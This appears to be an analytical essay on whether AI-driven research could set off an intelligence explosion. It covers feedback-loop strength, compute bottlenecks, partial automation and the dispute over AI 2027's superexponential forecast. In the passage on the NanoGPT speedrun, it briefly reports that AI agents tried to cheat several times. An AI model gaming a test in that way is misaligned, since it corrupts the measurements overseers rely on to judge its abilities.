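In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden wrote another Forethought report, on how quick and big a software explosion would be. In the growth equation, the amount of progress an automated laboratory could fit into one year depends on r and on how much research effort rises when AI takes over the research.

That rise could be large. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Noahpinion, estimates that one automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a calendar week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and wouldn't stop for nights or weekends.

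Suppose that total research effort rises 50-fold and that λ is 0.5. Software then improves about seven times as fast as before, and a doubling that used to take six months takes 26 days. What happens afterwards depends on β:

- With β at 0.7, r is about 0.7 and progress slows from the first day. The first year still brings about eight doublings, which is four years of progress at the old pace.
- With β at 0.5, r is exactly 1 and the first year brings about seven years of progress.
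- With β at 0.3, r is about 1.7 and the formula reaches infinity in less than seven months. Something outside the equation, such as the time it takes to train a model, would then set the pace.

So a forecast that leaves out feedback could be several years too slow even if the loop never sustains itself. Debates about the threshold tend to obscure this. The value of r becomes more important than the size of the jump only after the first few doublings.

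The size of the jump is the weak point of the calculation. R includes computing power for experiments, which doesn't rise 50-fold just because a laboratory has more researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies how far researchers can substitute for that computing power. If they are a poor substitute, the jump will be much smaller than you would expect from the number of AI researchers.

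### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so a test of the present loop must measure how much its help is worth. Cunningham and colleagues built their model for this purpose. Its centre is the *core feedback loop*, in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if

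r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

With full automation in the simple equation above, doubling S doubles R, so the last two terms multiply to exactly 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. With partial automation, the two terms usually multiply to less than 1, so r has to be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They base the last term on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, which is 6.5 in the formula's units. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition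 if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they estimate it from a rough comparison over time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic engineers reported in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of 0.56. For the loop's strength to reach 1, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

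They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. That conclusion is reasonable, but the calculation behind it is fragile. In a research note published by METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

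The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, as the paper acknowledges, because it rests on engineers' own impressions. It also measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. But the condition concerns the return from the next point, and 9% is an average over 16 points, which understates the current return if returns have been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points or fewer, the recent return would be above 15% and the loop would already sustain itself.

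Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the middle term, using laboratories' spending. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers shows how much it would gain from running more of them. Multiplying this share by a measure of how well better AI substitutes for more AI, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3, gives the gain in research effort per ECI point. For that gain to reach 15%, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the measure is 0.3, and all of it if the measure is 0.15. Laboratories don't publish the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the middle term is rising quickly, but not how high it is now.

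### Naam's estimate and the inputs behind it

Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it needs to become only 1.8 times stronger. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, the research group to which Cunningham and his co-authors belong, so the difference may well come from the inputs.

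Changing one or two inputs at a time shows how much the result depends on them. The labour rows assume that AI multiplies only the salary share of research spending, and that this share is a third, close to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it must get |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values: fourfold gain over 16 points | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
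| Twofold gain | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Fourfold gain, in labour only | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Twofold gain, in labour only | 0.09 | 11 times |
| Fourfold gain, all in the last eight points | 1.1 | Already above 1 |
| Fourfold gain, algorithms improving tenfold a year | 1.2 | Already above 1 |

If AI makes researchers two to four times as productive and labour accounts for a third of research, the result is a range very similar to Naam's. Both assumptions are reasonable within limits. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to two times, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves warn that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity.

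The last two rows are harder for Naam's side to dismiss. Estimates of algorithmic progress for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the upper estimate pushes the loop past the threshold even if the other inputs stay the same. But an optimist who uses that estimate should also apply AI's help to labour alone, which brings the loop's strength back down to about 0.4.

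The disagreement is mostly about how much laboratories' total research output rises with each new model and how fast their algorithms improve, both of which laboratories could measure. Public evidence suggests that the loop is two to ten times too weak to sustain itself, with a smaller chance that it has already crossed the threshold. That evidence supports neither I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion nor confidence that the threshold is far off. Even a factor of five may not be a wide margin, because the gain in research output from each new model was close to zero in early 2025, and nobody knows how quickly it will grow as AI takes over more kinds of research work.

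Noahpinion summarizes three other arguments from Naam. The first is that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process, which supports a low value for the middle term. The second is that research has diminishing returns and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. That is correct, but r already accounts for it, so it should not count against the loop a second time. The third is that progress shows no sign of speeding up. METR has since estimated that Anthropic improves its models at about twice the rate it did before October 2025, according to the essay *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), although critics dispute how much can be concluded from that figure. Even a steady trend would be weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

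Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems. In both fields, he argues, researchers can check an AI's answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. If he is right, the middle term could rise abruptly, and an average over the past two years would be a poor guide to the next. The argument is strongest for work such as making code run faster, where a test gives a clear result within hours. It is weaker for choosing which large, expensive experiment to run.

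This limit could also confine the acceleration to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs feedback only from the narrow ones to sustain itself. Progress in algorithms, coding and mathematics might then accelerate while other abilities stay near their old trend. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding alone would have huge social effects in the near term. A forecaster who extrapolates a coding benchmark could therefore greatly underestimate progress in coding but be about right for most other work.

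### Firms that share improvements

The calculations so far assume the loop runs inside one laboratory, but firms read each other's papers, use the same software, hire each other's staff and sometimes rent each other's models. Burtsev extends his model to several firms and finds that the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single firm could do so alone.

Suppose an improvement at either of two equal firms leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same firm and 0.4 at the other. Each firm has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, so its gains would die away without the other firm. With transfers between them, each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements in total, and progress sustains itself. With four such firms, each would need to pass on only a little over 0.1 to each of the others to cross the threshold. For unequal firms, Burtsev puts all the transfers in a matrix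 and takes its largest eigenvalue, which plays the same role as R_AI. He derives this result for immediate transfers. In his one-firm model, delay slows amplification without moving the threshold, and slow transfers between firms would probably have a similar effect.

Raising Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 to allow for gains that spread from one developer to another would be a mistake, because their estimate of algorithmic progress comes from language models in general and already includes those gains. The r they calculate therefore describes the field better than it describes any one company. But their estimate of AI's help comes from the engineers of one firm, which may be ahead of the rest.

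When a company stops publishing its methods, its internal feedback loop stays as strong as before, but the industry's loop weakens. The company also loses the improvements it would have gained from others building on its work.

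## Partial automation, human work and experiment compute

When AI takes over part of a research project, the part that people still do sets the pace. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does the tasks that filled a share f of that time, so fast that they take no time at all. People need as long as before for the rest, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

| Share of research time automated | Days left out of 100 | Speed-up |
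|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2× |
| 80% | 20 | 5× |
| 90% | 10 | 10× |
| 95% | 5 | 20× |
| 99% | 1 | 100× |

Most of the speedup from automation comes late. If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, research is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. The ninth year adds more speed than the first eight together. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the early years would miss the later speedup, even though the automated share rose steadily.

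The late jump requires the last tasks to be as easy to automate as the first ones. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes instead that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do by a fixed percentage. If that share halved every year, the formula would give a speed-up that doubled every year, with no sudden jump. If AI never learned to do the last 5% of tasks, research could never go more than 20 times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion, provided automation advances quickly enough.

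A company that watches only for full automation can therefore miss a large change in pace. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May 2026, METR objected that this argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. At 90% automation, a laboratory still depends on its staff but could in principle work ten times as fast. METR also criticized the report's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because its own evaluations had shown that the model could not automate research in key domains.

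### Why a large share of the code is a smaller share of the work

The formula overstates the speedup because it assumes that automated work takes no time. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people did, automating 90% of the work makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 9.2 times as fast. Even full automation would make it only ten times as fast. The formula also assumes that staff whose tasks are automated can do the remaining ones equally well, and that AI creates no new work for them.

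Automation often creates new work. Computer engineers know the formula's logic as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says the company has already run into it. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

f is a share of working *time*, which can be much smaller than AI's share of the output. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, automating all of it would only double their speed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued in October 2025 that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code were probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

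People can also respond to cheap code by using more of it, which the formula ignores. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026), in a research note published by METR, estimates what this means for a researcher's total output. If coding took half the time before AI, and everything else stays as slow as it was, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives

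output gain = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This is more than the twofold limit because, in this model, extra code can partly substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might build a quick test of an idea instead of discussing it at length.

Kwa finds that the output gain hardly depends on how well code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor replacement, researchers have little reason to write eight times as much of it unless coding has become extremely fast, perhaps 23 times as fast. That speedup would save them enough time to do much more of everything else. If code is a good replacement, a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

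The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for a middle value in that range, allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. A gain of 30% in the rest of the work would raise the simple model's estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

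### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

Even a laboratory with unlimited AI labour would have a limited number of chips for experiments. How much this limit slows the laboratory down depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between labour and compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

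In the usual model, with K for research compute and L for labour,

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The next table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute doesn't, if both inputs have equal weight and start at the same level.

| σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
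| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.89 | 2.9× | 7.3× | roughly 300× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no limit |

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and the fixed supply of chips eventually stops research effort from growing.

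Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From the size of that response, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

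But the companies' models also grew, and results from experiments on small models may not hold for large ones. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than computation got cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. Their economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

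The two estimates have opposite implications for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever the returns to research, r, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

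These conditions describe the long run and can mislead about the first few years. One of the paper's checks, which prices compute differently, lowers the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the critical value of 1 and 2.58 is above it. A σ of 0.89 formally rules out an explosion, but as the table shows, research effort could still grow about 300-fold before the shortage of chips stopped it, so progress could first speed up enormously. At a σ of 0.5, research effort could only double. Forecasts for the next few years therefore depend more on how far σ is below 1 than on whether it is below 1.

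The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a constant ratio, with a third as much compute for research as for training its released models. That ratio comes from a single press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

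This assumption weakens the second estimate the most, because it fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company and year. The analysis then estimates how companies substitute between experiments and researchers using data in which the number of experiments never changes. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence, however precise it looks.

The first estimate is not much more reliable. Wages, chip prices, model sizes and staff numbers all moved steadily over the decade, so the companies may have bought more compute per employee because they found that larger models work better, rather than because compute got cheaper. The staff figures also include people who don't do research. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49.

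Either estimate may also be a poor guide to the effects of automation, because the companies went from little compute per researcher to a lot, whereas automation would add many researchers to a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers might also become better than people at using small experiments to predict how large models behave. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, that would have the same effect as running more large experiments, easing the bottleneck.

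Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Their own test of the feedback loop requires only the gain in research effort from a small improvement in AI, not σ. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ.

### Converting overall pace into labour uplift

Companies and their engineers often use different numbers to describe how much AI helps. An engineer who reports a fourfold gain means *labour uplift*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests reading such a claim to mean that the company gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. The overall pace of AI progress rises by much less than fourfold, because it also depends on chips.

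As an example, take a 1.7-fold overall pace, the figure in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Suppose that half of past progress came from better software and half from larger training runs, and that training runs keep growing at their old rate. Software progress must then supply the whole increase:

0.5 + 0.5 × software progress = 1.7

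Software progress therefore has to be 2.4 times as fast as before. If it rises with the square root of labour, labour uplift must be 2.4², or about 5.8. This is the same calculation for other speeds:

| Overall pace | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.4× | 2× |
| 1.5× | 2× | 4× |
| 1.7× | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

The equal split and the square root are illustrative, and nobody has measured either well. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, a 1.7-fold pace needs a labour uplift of only 4.2. The required uplift depends even more on the exponent. With the equal split, an exponent of 0.7 lowers it to 3.5, and an exponent of 0.3 raises it to about 18. The table shows only the initial effect, before ideas get harder to find.

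A "doubling of the pace" can itself mean two things. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

research speed-up = labour uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes a labour uplift of 3.5 under Greenblatt's formula, compared with 9 for a doubling in the table. The exponents are almost the same, so most of the gap arises because the table also includes progress from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect.

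In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that Anthropic's researchers could still be more than twice as productive, and that the company hasn't published the method behind its claim.

Research effort can also grow a lot without AI's help reaching that mark. In Kwa's example, research compute grows eightfold in two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5. Total research effort grows about fivefold, but AI's help accounts for only a doubling. A trend line already includes similar growth in compute, so only the doubling would push progress above it.

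### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed evidence, which shows a large difference between carrying out research and directing it. The company regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and do not carry over to real training runs.

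AI can also run a whole project if somebody else defines it. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find a way for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

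Choosing what to do next remains harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked its models to propose a better step. Another Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, judged the answers. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But when the researcher had chosen a strong step, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

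In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic combined such work into an R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that work had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

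OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

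An outside review by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026, supports this division of labour between people and AI. It found that staff used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The human share of the work is therefore still large enough that the 1/(1 − f) formula implies big further gains if it shrinks.

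### Agents that take the easy gains

Work that AI does alone is easiest to value in a contest with a public record of human progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, 82 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. METR used the contest to calculate an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement, and below which the agent is cheaper.

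The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in training speed. METR then let several AI models work on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that survived checking, while GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for the total human effort behind the contest.

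The contest's organizer thought he could use about 70% of the agents' ideas but found most of them unoriginal. The agents also tried to cheat several times. Newer models had overtaken the ones tested by the time the results were published, and the results don't cover people working with AI, which is how most laboratories use it. The results are good evidence that those agents could not replace the contest's researchers, but weak evidence about how much AI helps researchers.

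Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree and an AI agent to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches:

apples left = λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are the search efforts of people and robots, adjusted for how quickly each finds apples. Robot effort appears only in the first term. If the robot can reach 30% of the apples, the other 70% remain after it has picked those, and a second robot of the same kind adds nothing. A second person would still help, because people can reach the whole tree.

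Earlier records in the speedrun show the difference between hard-to-find and easy-to-find improvements. Human researchers invented Muon, a new method for adjusting a model during training. It cut training time by 21%, and several developers of large models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems applied standard programming techniques and sped up training by about 1.2% and 0.9%. In a separate project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code in two days and kept about 20. The changes it kept cut training time by roughly 11% in total, but Karpathy did not consider them groundbreaking research.

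In the apple-picking model, unlike one in which AI makes every researcher faster, each new generation of agents produces a quick gain and then runs out of apples. People then continue from a higher level at their old proportional rate. A forecaster who mistook such a jump for a lasting acceleration would predict too much progress.

Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because new agents arrive every few months and human discoveries give them new improvements to find. A series of jumps can look like a steeper trend as long as each generation reaches a higher level than the last. Whether the series can sustain itself depends on how many easy improvements remain, and on the supply of chips, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, although Cunningham and Shetty expect AI's independent work to matter more in the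 long run.

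## Thresholds in what a given level of capability can do

AI progress can also change pace without AI contributing to research. Models that improve by the same amount every year may still suddenly become able to do a new kind of job, because that job requires a minimum level of some skill.

### Why longer tasks might come faster

The time horizon could grow superexponentially even if AI doesn't speed up any research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives this a probability of 40–45% and assumes that each doubling would then take 10% less time than the one before. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027.

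Suppose a system has a 16-hour horizon and the next doubling takes four months. A work-year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings away, or 28 months at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the system gets there in about 21 months. In general, with a first doubling time T and a shortening of α per doubling,

time for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n grows, this approaches T/α, so the system in the example passes every finite horizon within 40 months.

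| Each doubling is shorter by | Months from 16 hours to a work-year | Months to pass every finite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | no limit |
| 5% | 24 | 80 |
| 8% | 22 | 50 |
| 10% | 21 | 40 |
| 15% | 18 | 27 |

The choice of α moves the date of a one-year horizon by less than a year but can move the date of much longer horizons by several years.

Lifland and Jurkovic's main conceptual reason for the curve is that going from one month to two seems to require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. A system that can handle a one-month project can already plan, divide work, and notice and fix mistakes, and a two-month project mostly requires more of the same. The AI 2027 team guessed that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. That agrees with a 10% saving per doubling, compounded over about six doublings, since 0.9^6 is 0.53.

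In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal doubted that this holds even for people. An amateur can often do a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job usually needs someone with years of experience. Titotal was more doubtful about language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

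The available measurements favour titotal, but only for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than the step from 3 to 30 minutes, the opposite of what the curve predicts. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks of weeks to months, which METR's suite doesn't contain.

### Catching mistakes

A simple model of a long task shows how a shrinking doubling time could arise. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. An AI has about a 50% chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. If training halves the error rate, the AI can finish a chain twice as long with the same chance of success. Halving the error rate at regular intervals therefore gives ordinary exponential growth in the length of the chain.

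Suppose the AI learns to catch its own mistakes. If it catches half of them, its horizon doubles. If it catches 90%, the horizon is ten times as long, and if it catches all of them, the horizon has no limit. So if the share it catches rises by ten percentage points a year, the doubling time shrinks until the horizon becomes infinite. But the last mistakes may be the hardest to catch. If developers can only halve the number of uncaught mistakes at regular intervals, the horizon grows only exponentially.

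Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that models are getting better at this. In a sample of failed attempts, an early version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 cases, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came on harder tasks. These counts show that the skill is improving, but they don't show whether each further doubling requires a smaller improvement in it.

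The chain model is also too simple. It implies that a system's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but in METR's data it is a quarter to a sixth. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI.

### Whether a horizon can be infinite

Kwa and colleagues raised the other argument for a shrinking doubling time, which is that the trend must bend upward before AI can match people at tasks of every length.

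People disagree about this argument partly because they use "task length" to mean two different things. If length means difficulty, such as the number of steps a task needs, some tasks will always be too hard, so every horizon is finite. METR instead measures length by how long a task takes people. On that measure, an AI would have an infinite horizon if it could do everything people can do, even if it couldn't solve problems that would take a person forever.

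The required success rate is a more serious difficulty. To have an infinite 80% horizon, an AI must succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length. People succeed less often on longer tasks, so an AI that only equals them could still have a finite horizon. For this reason, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned the infinite-horizon argument in their original forecast but didn't fully endorse it.

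The AI Futures team gave the argument more weight in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025. Lifland imagines human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. If a programmer has a 2% chance of completing some task in one attempt, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. A programmer who can tell which attempt worked would therefore pass 80%. Lifland expects superintelligent AI to be more like programmers sped up a million times, who would need only about a 1.6 in a million chance per attempt to reach 80%.

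Both conditions are hard to meet in long projects. Attempts are not independent if they all fail for lack of the same idea, and it can take years to find out whether a year-long project has succeeded. Even if Lifland is right about superintelligent AI, the argument doesn't establish when the trend will bend. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but he thinks an earlier bend is more likely.

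### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

Lifland and Jurkovic set out to predict the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler model starts from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80% reliability, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. With the 10% shortening, the horizon after t months is

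15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

which becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028.

titotal objected that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The response's answer is that the doubling time belongs to a level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years just to reach 15 minutes.

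That answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends heavily on the doubling time, for which Lifland and Jurkovic give an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. With the same 10% shortening, the horizon would become infinite after 25 to 90 months.

The curve also makes a large disagreement between the two forecasters matter less. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Lifland thought ten years. These milestones are 28 months apart at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but less than eight months apart on the superexponential curve.

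titotal's strongest point concerns the data. METR's chart had 11 models, and titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to them about equally well, each with three adjustable numbers. One was AI 2027's type of curve, which becomes infinite before 2030. The other, in which growth speeds up more gently, predicts a horizon of a few months at that date. titotal then drew six curves with a plausible story for each, and the date of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures team agreed with this part of the critique. They accepted that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for their curve and said they relied more on the conceptual arguments.

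titotal also noticed that the model, run backwards, had AI progress in 2022 moving at only 0.6 times its 2024 pace. This conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The cause was a bug in the part of the model where AI helps with research, which applied to every curve, including the one labelled exponential. In a typical run, AI was supposed to make algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

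Fixing the bug made the median date about nine months later. Lifland had already made other changes in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, those changes and the corrections moved the simpler model's median, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Most of the delay came from the research feedback. The largest of the May changes, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added five months. These figures don't show how much the forecast would change if the curve were dropped altogether.

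Lifland has since become more confident in superexponential growth and says the original 45% was too low. The group's newer AI Futures Model keeps the same type of curve, but with a median shortening of 8% per doubling instead of 10%. Lifland chose this figure largely by judgement. He estimated how hard each doubling is before he knew what his estimates implied for the curve, and they suggested that the curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones.

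The newer model applies the shortening to effective compute rather than time, so each doubling of the horizon needs 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. If effective compute also grew 8% more slowly with each doubling, the doubling time would stay the same. A chip shortage could therefore keep the trend line straight even if longer tasks get easier to master.

### Sudden jumps on benchmarks

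Benchmark scores are a more direct test of whether steady improvements in training can produce sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It called these abilities "emergent" and argued that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted them. In arithmetic, for example, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply.

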